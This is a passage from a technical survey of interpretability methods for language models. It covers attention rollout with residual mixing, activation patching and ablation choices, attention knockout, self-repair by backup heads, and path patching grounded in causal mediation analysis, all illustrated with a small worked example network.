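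The spike depends just as strongly on α. With 24 layers and α = 1/2, its weight is 6 × 10^−8, about the same as one token in the middle of a 2,048-token prompt. With α = 1/24, its weight is 36% of the total. A residual connection therefore gives the last token a large weight only if attention contributes little in each layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that for any constant α above zero, the spike disappears as the number of layers grows.

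Chowdhury also claims that ordinary training doesn't overcome the initial bias. The main evidence is a comparison between untrained and pretrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts. Both versions had the U-shape. The ratio between its highest and lowest points was about 100 before pretraining and about 1,000 after, and the pretrained model had new spikes where one document ended and another began.

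The U-shape persists after training, but it may have a different cause. Trained attention is far from uniform, so the closed form no longer applies, and the deeper valley must come from something that training changed. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the data could be responsible. A separate run followed the profile from random weights, but only for 100 steps on a pool of 50 documents.

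Another weakness is that the experiment measures the gradient of the sum of all logits. This sum can change without affecting the prediction, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability the same. The prediction can also change while the sum stays fixed, if one logit rises and another falls by the same amount. In an untrained network, the choice of metric hardly affects the shape of the profile, because position and content separate almost completely. In a trained network, a token's effect on the sum could be very different from its effect on the predicted word.

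Chowdhury also argues that tokens in the middle effectively learn more slowly because less gradient reaches them. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from tokens near the ends also applies in the middle. The result about RoPE applies only to untrained models, since Wu and colleagues found that RoPE did change the position bias of trained networks. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome, or that gradient size measures how accurately a model retrieves information.

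### What attention weights leave out

What a head moves depends on both the attention weight and the value vector, transformed by the output matrix. A large weight on a short vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one, and two vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel. Chowdhury mentions a common explanation of attention sinks, that models learn to place surplus attention on the first token. If so, a high weight on that token doesn't mean the head is moving much content from it.

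Vector-aware measures include the missing factors. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced one in 2022 called ALTI. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a similar score. They compute the vector c_j that attention brings from each position j, add these vectors to get the total a, and measure how much shorter a would be without c_j:

score of j = max(0, ‖a‖ − ‖a − c_j‖)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each score by the total of the scores gives weights that add up to 1. These weights can replace the attention weights in a rollout.

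Suppose that a head reads three tokens and, for simplicity, each transformed value is a single number:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 11% |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 89% |
| Third | 0.1 | −3 | −0.30 | 0% |

The total is 0.77. The first token has most of the attention but a small share of the score. The third token scores zero because it opposes the total, although removing it would increase the head's output from 0.77 to 1.07. The score measures how much a token supports the result, so it can miss a token whose removal would have a substantial effect. It is also computed one layer at a time, so it doesn't measure whether later layers use the head's output.

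### Measuring the residual share

Herasimchyk and colleagues keep the form of rollout with a residual connection, but they measure attention's share λ separately in each layer:

λ = (‖stream after‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖stream before‖) / (2 × ‖stream after‖)

The bars mean the ordinary length of the vectors, taken over all positions together. The formula averages two estimates of what attention contributes, the length of its output and the amount by which that output lengthens the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2. Then λ is 1/6 if the two point in the same direction, about 0.11 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

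The paper first proves that, in rollout with a finite number of layers, the causal mask moves weight towards early tokens as layers are added. It also proves that a stronger residual connection moves weight towards recent tokens, as does a position encoding that favours nearby ones. The proofs assume that, in each layer, a later position never gives more total attention to the first k tokens than an earlier position does. This assumption almost always held in the averaged attention patterns of the models studied.

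Their main theorem extends Wu and colleagues' result to networks with residual connections, under similar limits on the size of the weights. If the sum of λ over all layers grows without limit, the first token gets all the weight, but if the sum stays finite, every token keeps some weight at its own position.

Both cases can occur in the three-token example. With λ = 1/2 in every layer, the first token has about 94% of the weight after 12 layers and the last token has less than 1%. A residual connection of constant strength therefore only delays the collapse. If λ starts at 1/2 and halves with each layer, its sum never exceeds 1, and the last token keeps about 47% of the weight however many layers there are. Real models have a fixed number of layers, so neither limit applies exactly. But the theorem also bounds how far a finite model can be from collapse, and this bound depends on the total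 attention share rather than on the number of layers alone.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the method on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five used ALiBi, and five used RoPE in all or some of their layers. For the ALiBi models, the researchers computed the rollout from only the causal mask and the distance penalties, which don't depend on the text. This wasn't possible for the RoPE models because RoPE rotates queries and keys, which do depend on the text, so the researchers used the vector-aware scores averaged over many texts.

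They compared each prediction with the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The measure of error was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one has to move the weight, on average, to turn one profile into the other. A distance of 1 would mean moving all of it from one end of the prompt to the other. With three collections of text, there were 30 combinations of model and data:

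| Treatment of the residual connection | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| Fixed (λ = 1/2) | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

Measured mixing had the smallest error in all 30 combinations. The fixed share was hardly better than leaving out the residual connection, because a fixed share also leads to collapse in models this deep.

Gradients describe only very small changes, so the researchers also used token blank-out, which sets one token's embedding to zero and records the change in the predicted token's logit, for all ten models on one collection of text. The mean distances were 0.64 without the residual connection, 0.63 with a fixed share and 0.10 with the measured share. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed from each other by 0.06, so the remaining error is not much larger than the disagreement between the two measures of influence.

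The comparison makes the older methods look especially poor. A prediction that puts nearly all its weight on the first token has an error about equal to the average position of the measured influence, which here is about 62% of the way through the text. Putting all the weight on the last token would give an error of roughly 0.38. The published comparisons don't include a last-token prediction or a flat profile, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the shape of the influence and how much from avoiding a collapse onto the first token.

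The error also depends on how λ is measured. A simpler formula divides the length of the attention output by the sum of the lengths of the output and the stream. On one collection of text, its mean error was 0.24, against 0.10 for the main formula. The simpler formula did better than the main one on three of the five ALiBi models but much worse on the RoPE models. With 2,048 tokens, the main formula still had the smallest error for every model, although its advantage over a fixed share was sometimes small (for BLOOM-7B1, the distances were 0.14 and 0.15).

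Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested whether the theory could predict the effect of an intervention. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and measured how the first and last 26 tokens' shares of influence changed. The theory predicted the correct direction in all 24 comparisons, although in four the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In MPT-7B, the theory predicted that weakening attention would raise the last 26 tokens' share by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. The rollout kept the original attention patterns, whereas in the real model the change also affected what later layers computed and where they attended.

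This success is limited to predicting average influence by position. For an ALiBi model, two texts of the same length would have nearly identical predicted profiles, since the content can affect the prediction only through λ, and the researchers average even that over many texts. In the Mary-and-John task, such a profile could estimate how much a token at the second "John"'s position usually matters, but it couldn't show that this particular token matters because it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The researchers leave to future work whether the profile explains why models retrieve information poorly from the middle of a prompt.

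### Too much information for one vector

Researchers also use the shape of the graph to predict over-squashing, a concept from graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes it as the loss or distortion that occurs when a network compresses too much information into a vector of fixed size. If every node has k neighbours, the amount of information that can reach one node through l layers grows like k^l, but the node's vector stays the same size. In a language model, the vector at the last position has to hold everything from the prompt that the next prediction requires.

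*Transformers Need Glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) applied this idea to language models. According to the summary in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026), certain different prompts can produce almost the same vector at the last position. This could happen with uniform attention, where replacing one token out of 100 changes 1% of the average that a head computes, but replacing one out of 10,000 changes only 0.01%. A trained head can avoid this by attending strongly to the token that matters, so how much information is lost depends on the weights and the prompt as well as the graph.

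Lee and Clark also derive a limit on how sensitive the vector at a later position can be to an earlier token. For r layers, it is:

sensitivity ≤ C^r × the entry for the two positions in (I + A(r)) × … × (I + A(1))

C is a constant that covers the size of the other operations. Each factor I + A is twice the matrix ½I + ½A, so the product is 2^r times Abnar and Zuidema's rollout with half the signal on the residual path. In the three-token example, the product gives 23/18, 17/18 and 32/18, the same ranking as before.

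Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this form of rollout predicts measured influence poorly in deep models. The two results are compatible because the real sensitivity can be far below an upper limit. A small value would rule out a strong influence from a token, but a large value shows only that the graph and the attention weights allow one.

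## Ablation and activation patching: what removing or replacing a component shows

Researchers test whether a trained model uses a component for a prediction by changing the component's output while the model runs and measuring how the prediction changes. Ablation replaces the output with an uninformative value, such as zero. Activation patching replaces it with its value on another prompt. Both methods affect every path through the component at once, and the result depends on the replacement value and on how later components respond.

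### Two runs and one replaced value

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses patching to study how language models count letters. One of its prompt pairs is "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is", for which the correct answers are one and two. With "apple" as the reference, the experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the "apple" prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position. Record the score of the correct answer.
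2. Run the model on the "ada" prompt and record the score of the same answer, which is now wrong.
3. Run it on "ada" again, but overwrite the stream at one layer and position with the value saved from "apple". Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the score once more and calculate how much of the difference has come back:

share restored = (patched − counterfactual) / (reference − counterfactual)

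A share of 0 means the replaced value made no difference, and a share of 1 means it restored the whole score. Repeating the last two steps for every layer and position shows where the model holds information that distinguishes the two prompts.

In the running example, the reference x = 1 gives y = 1.8 and the counterfactual x = 0 gives y = 0. To restore f0, we keep x at 0 and set the output of f0 to 0.5, its reference value. The input to f1 is then 0.5, which is below the threshold, so y is 0.5 and the share restored is 28%.

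We can also run the experiment in the other direction, keeping x at 1 and setting the output of f0 to 0, its counterfactual value. The input to f1 falls from 1.5 to 1, its output falls from 0.3 to 0, and y falls from 1.8 to 1. Of this 0.8 drop, 0.5 comes from losing f0's direct contribution to the output, and 0.3 comes from losing f1's contribution because its input has changed.

We can divide the 0.8 in this way only because we can look inside the network. Two of the four paths go through f0, and replacing its output changes both, so the experiment measures only their total effect. Replacing f1's output lowers y by 0.3, but the test of f0 already included that same 0.3. Adding up the effects of separate components can therefore count an influence twice.

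### Restoring a value and inserting one

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the two directions of activation patching denoising and noising. Denoising copies a value from the reference run into the counterfactual run, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a value from the counterfactual run into the reference run, which tests whether the original value was necessary.

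Restoring f0 recovers 28% of the difference in y, while replacing it loses 44%. The results differ because f1 needs both of its inputs to pass the threshold, so restoring only one doesn't turn f1 on, but removing one is enough to turn it off.

When components duplicate each other, restoring one can reveal an effect that replacing one does not. Suppose two heads each supply the right name and either one is enough. Replacing one head's output with its counterfactual value does no damage, but restoring one head's reference output in the counterfactual run brings the answer back. A search that only inserts counterfactual values would therefore miss both heads. Components that work only in combination show the opposite pattern, so a search that only restores reference values would underestimate them.

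*Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this distinction when interpreting a test on Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a different mechanism from attention. Restoring the hidden state after layer 22, at the position where the model gives its answer, recovered 97.5% of the logit difference on a parity task and 98.4% on a bracket-matching task. The paper concludes that the state is close to sufficient, but that the test does not show whether it is necessary. Only one block follows the patched point, so little remained in the model that could have undone the change.

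### Choosing the replacement value

Many tasks have no natural counterfactual prompt, so researchers often replace a component's output with a value that doesn't require one. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen prompt. Adding random noise damages the original value without removing it completely.

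*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component's output with a constant trained to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

The running example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that the network receives x = 0 half the time and x = 1 half the time, and that we ablate f0 on every input. The table gives the average squared change in y:

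| Ablation of f0 | Replacement value | Average squared change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.32 |
| Resampled | 0 or 0.5 at random | 0.22 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.10 |

None of these four replacements depends on x, so they all remove the same information, yet zero ablation does three times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson distinguish two causes of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component computed about the input. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement itself, which can make later components respond as if the input were a different one, or one unlike any input from training.

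"Optimal ablation for interpretability" proves that optimal ablation does the least damage of any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the input. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constants, so it can't be lower than the loss under the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. The paper therefore attributes all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing.

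On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimally ablating the median head or MLP was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from Wang and colleagues' counterfactual prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

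Optimal ablation also misses part of what a component contributes, because it measures only the value of information that varies between prompts. If a component writes the same useful vector on every prompt in a task, the trained constant can reproduce that vector, and the component's measured importance is zero. Zero ablation would show that the model depends on the component, because it removes everything the component adds.

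### Values that no input would produce

Suppose x in the running example always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The output of f0 then stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and f1 is always on. At x = 1, replacing the output of f0 with any other value in that range changes y by at most 0.1. Replacing it with zero lowers y by 0.8, because the input to f1 drops below the threshold and turns f1 off. Judging by zero ablation, f0 would seem to control whether f1 is on, although f1 never turns off in normal use.

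A value from a real prompt is safer, but it can still combine unnaturally with the model's other values. In the original example, x = 1 and an output of 0 from f0 never occur together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the counterfactual prompt by swapping in different tokens. It gives tentative evidence, from models of up to 6 billion parameters, that some other ways of corrupting a prompt make the model behave abnormally. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score answers, reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of inputs.

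The method used to corrupt a prompt can change where a model appears to store facts. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to locate the components that recall a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the outputs of a few layers at a time to see which ones made the model predict "Paris" again.

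Li and Janson repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noise. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. They then restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last position. The best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability with noise, while layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

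Noise therefore spread small effects over most of the model, while the constant concentrated the effect in a few late layers. The peak was higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to minimise the probability still missing after restoration. That training would not explain the lower recovery in the middle layers.

### Blocking attention between positions

Patching a head's output shows that the head matters, but not which token its information came from. Attention knockout instead tests a connection between two positions, one of which attends to the other. The researcher sets the attention score for that connection to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the attention weight zero, so no information can pass directly between the two positions in that layer.

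*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt contains a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"), and the model has to supply the answer ("Apple"). Geva and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

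They blocked the last position from attending to the subject tokens and, in a separate test, to the other tokens. Each block covered every head in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, because if they blocked only one layer, the last position might read the same information in the next. They moved the window through the model and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

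Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first collects information about the relation and later uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

To see what the last subject token contains by that stage, they also converted its residual stream into words with the model's output matrix. In the upper layers, close to 50% of the top 50 words were related to the subject. The early MLPs supplied most of this information.

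Knockout blocks only direct steps between the chosen positions, so information can still travel between them through a third position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) tested this by preventing all the relation tokens except the last from attending to the subject. This changed what heads extracted from the relation tokens, so some information about the subject normally moves there first. The drop that Geva and colleagues measured when they blocked the relation tokens could therefore be partly due to losing information about the subject.

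Blocking attention to one token also increases the head's other attention weights, because softmax weights must add up to one. If a head gives 59% of its attention to one token, the average for the Name Mover Heads, blocking that token would multiply its other weights by about 2.4. The head would then write an unusual mixture to the residual stream, which could itself worsen the model's performance.

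The main result about the subject has held in later work. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a notable drop in GPT-2 and two Mamba models when it cut off the last position from the subject in the later middle layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the method to prompts in English and other languages, and found large drops in layers 10 to 20 for both. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses knockout to find harmful routes. It gives a model a question with irrelevant images, blocks the text from attending to those images in layers 9 to 17, and counts how many of the answers the images had made wrong become correct again.

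### When later components make up for the loss

Ablating a component can have a small effect even when that component normally contributes a lot to the output. In the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues found that when they removed the Name Mover Heads, other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began to copy the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three Name Mover Heads in the same task changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57.

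In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation, now called self-repair, in a larger model. They compared two measures of a component's importance. The total effect is the change in the model's output when you replace the component's value and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when you replace that value but keep every other component's output as it was. In the running example, f0 has a total effect of 0.8 and a direct effect of 0.5.

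A single run is enough to compute a component's direct effect on a logit. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so if the last normalisation is held fixed, multiplying a component's output by the model's output matrix gives its contribution to each logit.

McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because an ablation also removes input that later components need. They tested all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing activations with values from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

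Two responses accounted for the difference. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's preferred answer. For example, after they ablated layer 18, layer 20 took over part of its role. Late MLPs, which had been reducing that score, also reduced it less after the ablation. Together, they restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair might be caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair can't depend on it.

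Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair for each token as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In the running example, the same formula gives −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3. The negative value means the later layer made the drop larger, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

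They found self-repair in many late heads across several families of models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect was hardly related to the damage from removing them. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

### How normalisation and single neurons contribute

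Some self-repair involves no backup component at all. The last normalisation divides the final stream by a scale that grows with the stream's length. A head that supports the likely answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it lowers the scale and increases everything that remains. If r is the old scale divided by the new one:

change in the logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

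If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% increase in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured r for one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. When they replaced the head's output with resampled values, r was above 1 on 91% of those tokens, compared with 99% for mean values and 100% for zeros. Zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting it.

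Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. Their paper also describes it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in an experiment on true and false statements. That experiment disturbed single neurons rather than whole heads, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show that the 30% isn't a general constant.

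A few neurons also produced much of the repair in Rushing and Nanda's tests. These neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

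Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair, such as rescaling by normalisation, may be a side effect of putting the model in a state it never reaches on its own. But their evidence from the backup heads suggests a more systematic mechanism. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin to copy names in the Mary-and-John task when given the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads read. The backup heads therefore already have this ability in the intact model, where the Name Mover Heads may be signalling that the name has already been copied.

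### Measuring a component despite self-repair

A change to the second layer of the running example turns it into a backup. Let f1(z) = max(0, 1.4 − z), so that it responds only when its input is too small. At x = 1, f0 still outputs 0.5, the input to f1 is 1.5, and f1 outputs nothing:

| Test at x = 1 | y | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.5 | |
| Remove f0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Remove f1 | 1.5 | 0 |
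| Remove f0 and hold f1 at its original output | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Remove both | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Removing one layer at a time suggests that f0 hardly matters and f1 doesn't matter at all. The path from f0 through f1 contributes nothing useful until ablating f0 lowers the input to f1, at which point the path offsets most of the loss.

Holding later components at their original outputs prevents them from compensating, so the measured change is f0's direct effect, 0.5, which is what f0 contributes in the intact network. In a transformer, one can freeze only the normalisation, or freeze every later head and MLP. With path patching, one can choose which routes may respond.

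Direct effects are a poor substitute for ablation in early layers, however. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they work by supplying input to later layers. The S-Inhibition Heads similarly work by steering the Name Mover Heads. Rushing and Nanda note that researchers who only want to know which components matter may not need exact effect sizes. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Components near the cut-off for importance could still be misclassified.

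Removing components together reveals backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a known group, such as the Name Mover Heads. They measure the effect of every head outside the group, first with the group present and then with it removed, and rank the heads by the increase. In the modified example, the effect of f1 rises from 0 to 0.4 when f0 is removed.

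Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight known backup heads. It placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. They also prove that scores that use only the intact model cannot detect some backups, because an inactive backup and a useless component can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect in that model.

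Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that did about as much damage when removed as the Name Mover Heads. Removing these groups didn't expose the backups (40%). When they removed the Name Mover Heads but held the heads selected by their ranking at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, so those heads accounted for much of the repair. The method still requires a researcher to know the main group in advance.

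*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) combines joint ablation with restoration in a transformer with four residual streams instead of one. Learned matrices mix the streams between layers. For each pair of streams, the researchers set both to zero at one layer and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of the divergence this removed.

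When Peng and colleagues removed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage on average and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that either stream can largely substitute for the other. The difference was larger for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both raises the KL divergence four times as much as removing one, so restoring either stream would undo 75% of the increase even if neither could replace the other. Peng and colleagues also held the mixing matrices at their original values, so the model couldn't compensate by mixing the streams differently. They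 tested only one model, which has 781 million parameters and passed their knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

### Dormant backups and permanent counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues question whether the components behind self-repair are dormant before an ablation. They argue that these components, which they call counterweights, always work against the main one, and that an ablation merely releases this opposition.

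We can change the running example in the same way by setting f1(z) = −0.8 × (z − 1). At x = 1, f0 adds 0.5 and f1 subtracts 0.4, so y is 1.1. Without f0, f1 adds nothing and y is 1. Removing f0 lowers y by 0.1, the same amount as with the dormant backup.

Reducing f0 gradually distinguishes the two cases. A dormant backup outputs nothing until f0 falls below 0.4, and then its output rises. A counterweight's output changes from the first step, in proportion to the reduction. With a counterweight, the small total effect of 0.1 is f0's net influence in the intact network, where f1 always cancels most of f0's output. With a dormant backup, f0's influence in the intact network is 0.5, and the ablation understates it.

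Ahmad and colleagues patched neurons gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their original value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights responded. Of these, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the response at two steps in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

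They also tested the heads in the Mary-and-John task. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This can be consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads have little effect in the intact model, because a head's opposition to the Name Mover Heads could cancel a steady contribution of its own. Removing the head would then change little, even though it responds to every change in its input.

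The evidence for a general rule is still limited. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical. They also point out that a good fit at intermediate steps doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The response levelled off beyond the opposite statement's value.

Layers can also oppose each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite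 directions. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models therefore removes both its output and part of the next layer's response to it. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this proportional correction can't explain the backup heads in the Mary-and-John task.

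## Path patching: changing the input along chosen routes

Replacing the output of f0 in the running example alters two routes at once, because f0 feeds both f1 and the final output. Path patching can separate these routes by changing the input along one or more chosen routes while keeping every other path at its original value. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for studying how a treatment produces its effect.

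### Effects along one route

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher can hold everyone's aspirin intake fixed. The indirect effect through aspirin is harder to isolate, because holding a variable fixed can't remove the direct effect.

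Pearl's solution is to switch paths instead of fixing variables. To measure the indirect effect, we withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken with the drug. The same idea works for any set of routes. Each variable receives the new value along the chosen edges and the old value along all the others. Suppose that X affects Z and W, that Z affects W and Y, and that W affects Y. The effect of changing X from x* to x along the route X → Z → W → Y is:

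effect = Y(z*, W(Z(x), x*)) − Y under x*

Here z* is the value of Z under x*. The formula uses Z twice, with its new value as an input to W and its old value as an input to Y.

No patient can supply both values, since a patient can't take a drug and not take it at the same time. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when this makes an effect impossible to calculate, even with data from every possible controlled experiment. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Everything in the example except the headaches affects survival directly.

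Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We then have to use a patient's pneumonia status with AZT for the direct effect of pneumonia on survival, and their status without AZT for its effect through antibiotics. To calculate the result, we need to know how often the same patient would have pneumonia in one condition but not the other, which no trial reveals. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

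Statisticians call a variable in pneumonia's position a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a treatment that works through two intermediate variables, the first of which also affects the second. The treatment can affect the outcome along four paths. Researchers can estimate the sum of the effects along the two paths through the first variable, but generally not each effect separately. Stronger assumptions help with some path effects. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) reviews a method that assumes certain variables are independent across different hypothetical conditions.

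The running example has the same four paths, with f0 as the recanting witness. But unlike a patient, a network can be run under both conditions. f0 outputs 0.5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. In a third run, we can send 0.5 to the output and 0 to f1. We can therefore calculate the effect of any path for any pair of inputs, without assuming what would have happened in the other condition.

However, re-running the network doesn't make the effects add up. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect plus the direct effect only if one of the two is measured in the reverse direction. In the running example, raising x from 0 to 1 raises y by 1.8. If only f0 responds, y rises by 0.5, which is the indirect effect. If everything except f0 responds, y rises by 1, which is the direct effect. The sum is 1.5, and the missing 0.3 comes from f1, which passes its threshold only when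 both changes occur. To measure the direct effect in reverse, we lower x from 1 to 0 while holding f0 at 0.5. This lowers y by 1.3, and 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8.

### A separate input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned Pearl's definition into a general test for neural networks. Their construction looks for any part of the graph whose output goes to more than one place. It copies that part, together with everything that feeds it, so that each destination has its own copy. Repeating this step eventually turns the graph into a tree in which every path starts from its own copy of the input. For the running example:

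y = x₁ + f0(x₂) + f1(x₃ + f0(x₄))

The four copies belong to the direct path, the path through f0, the path through f1, and the path through f0 then f1. When all four copies have the same value, the function equals the original. Changing only x₄ changes only the path through f0 then f1.

A hypothesis in this framework is a claim that certain paths are important and the rest are not. To test it, the researcher feeds the reference input to the important paths and the counterfactual input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. Three quantities measure how far it moves:

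average unexplained effect = average distance between the original output and the patched output

average total effect = average distance between the original output and the output on the counterfactual input

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

The averages run over many pairs of inputs. The distance can be an absolute difference, as in the table below, or a measure such as KL divergence. At x = 1, with a counterfactual of 0, some possible hypotheses score as follows:

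| Paths claimed to be important | Patched y | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.8 | 0 | 100% |
| Direct, through f0, through f1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 83% |
| Direct, through f0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 83% |
| Direct only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 56% |
| None | 0 | 1.8 | 0% |

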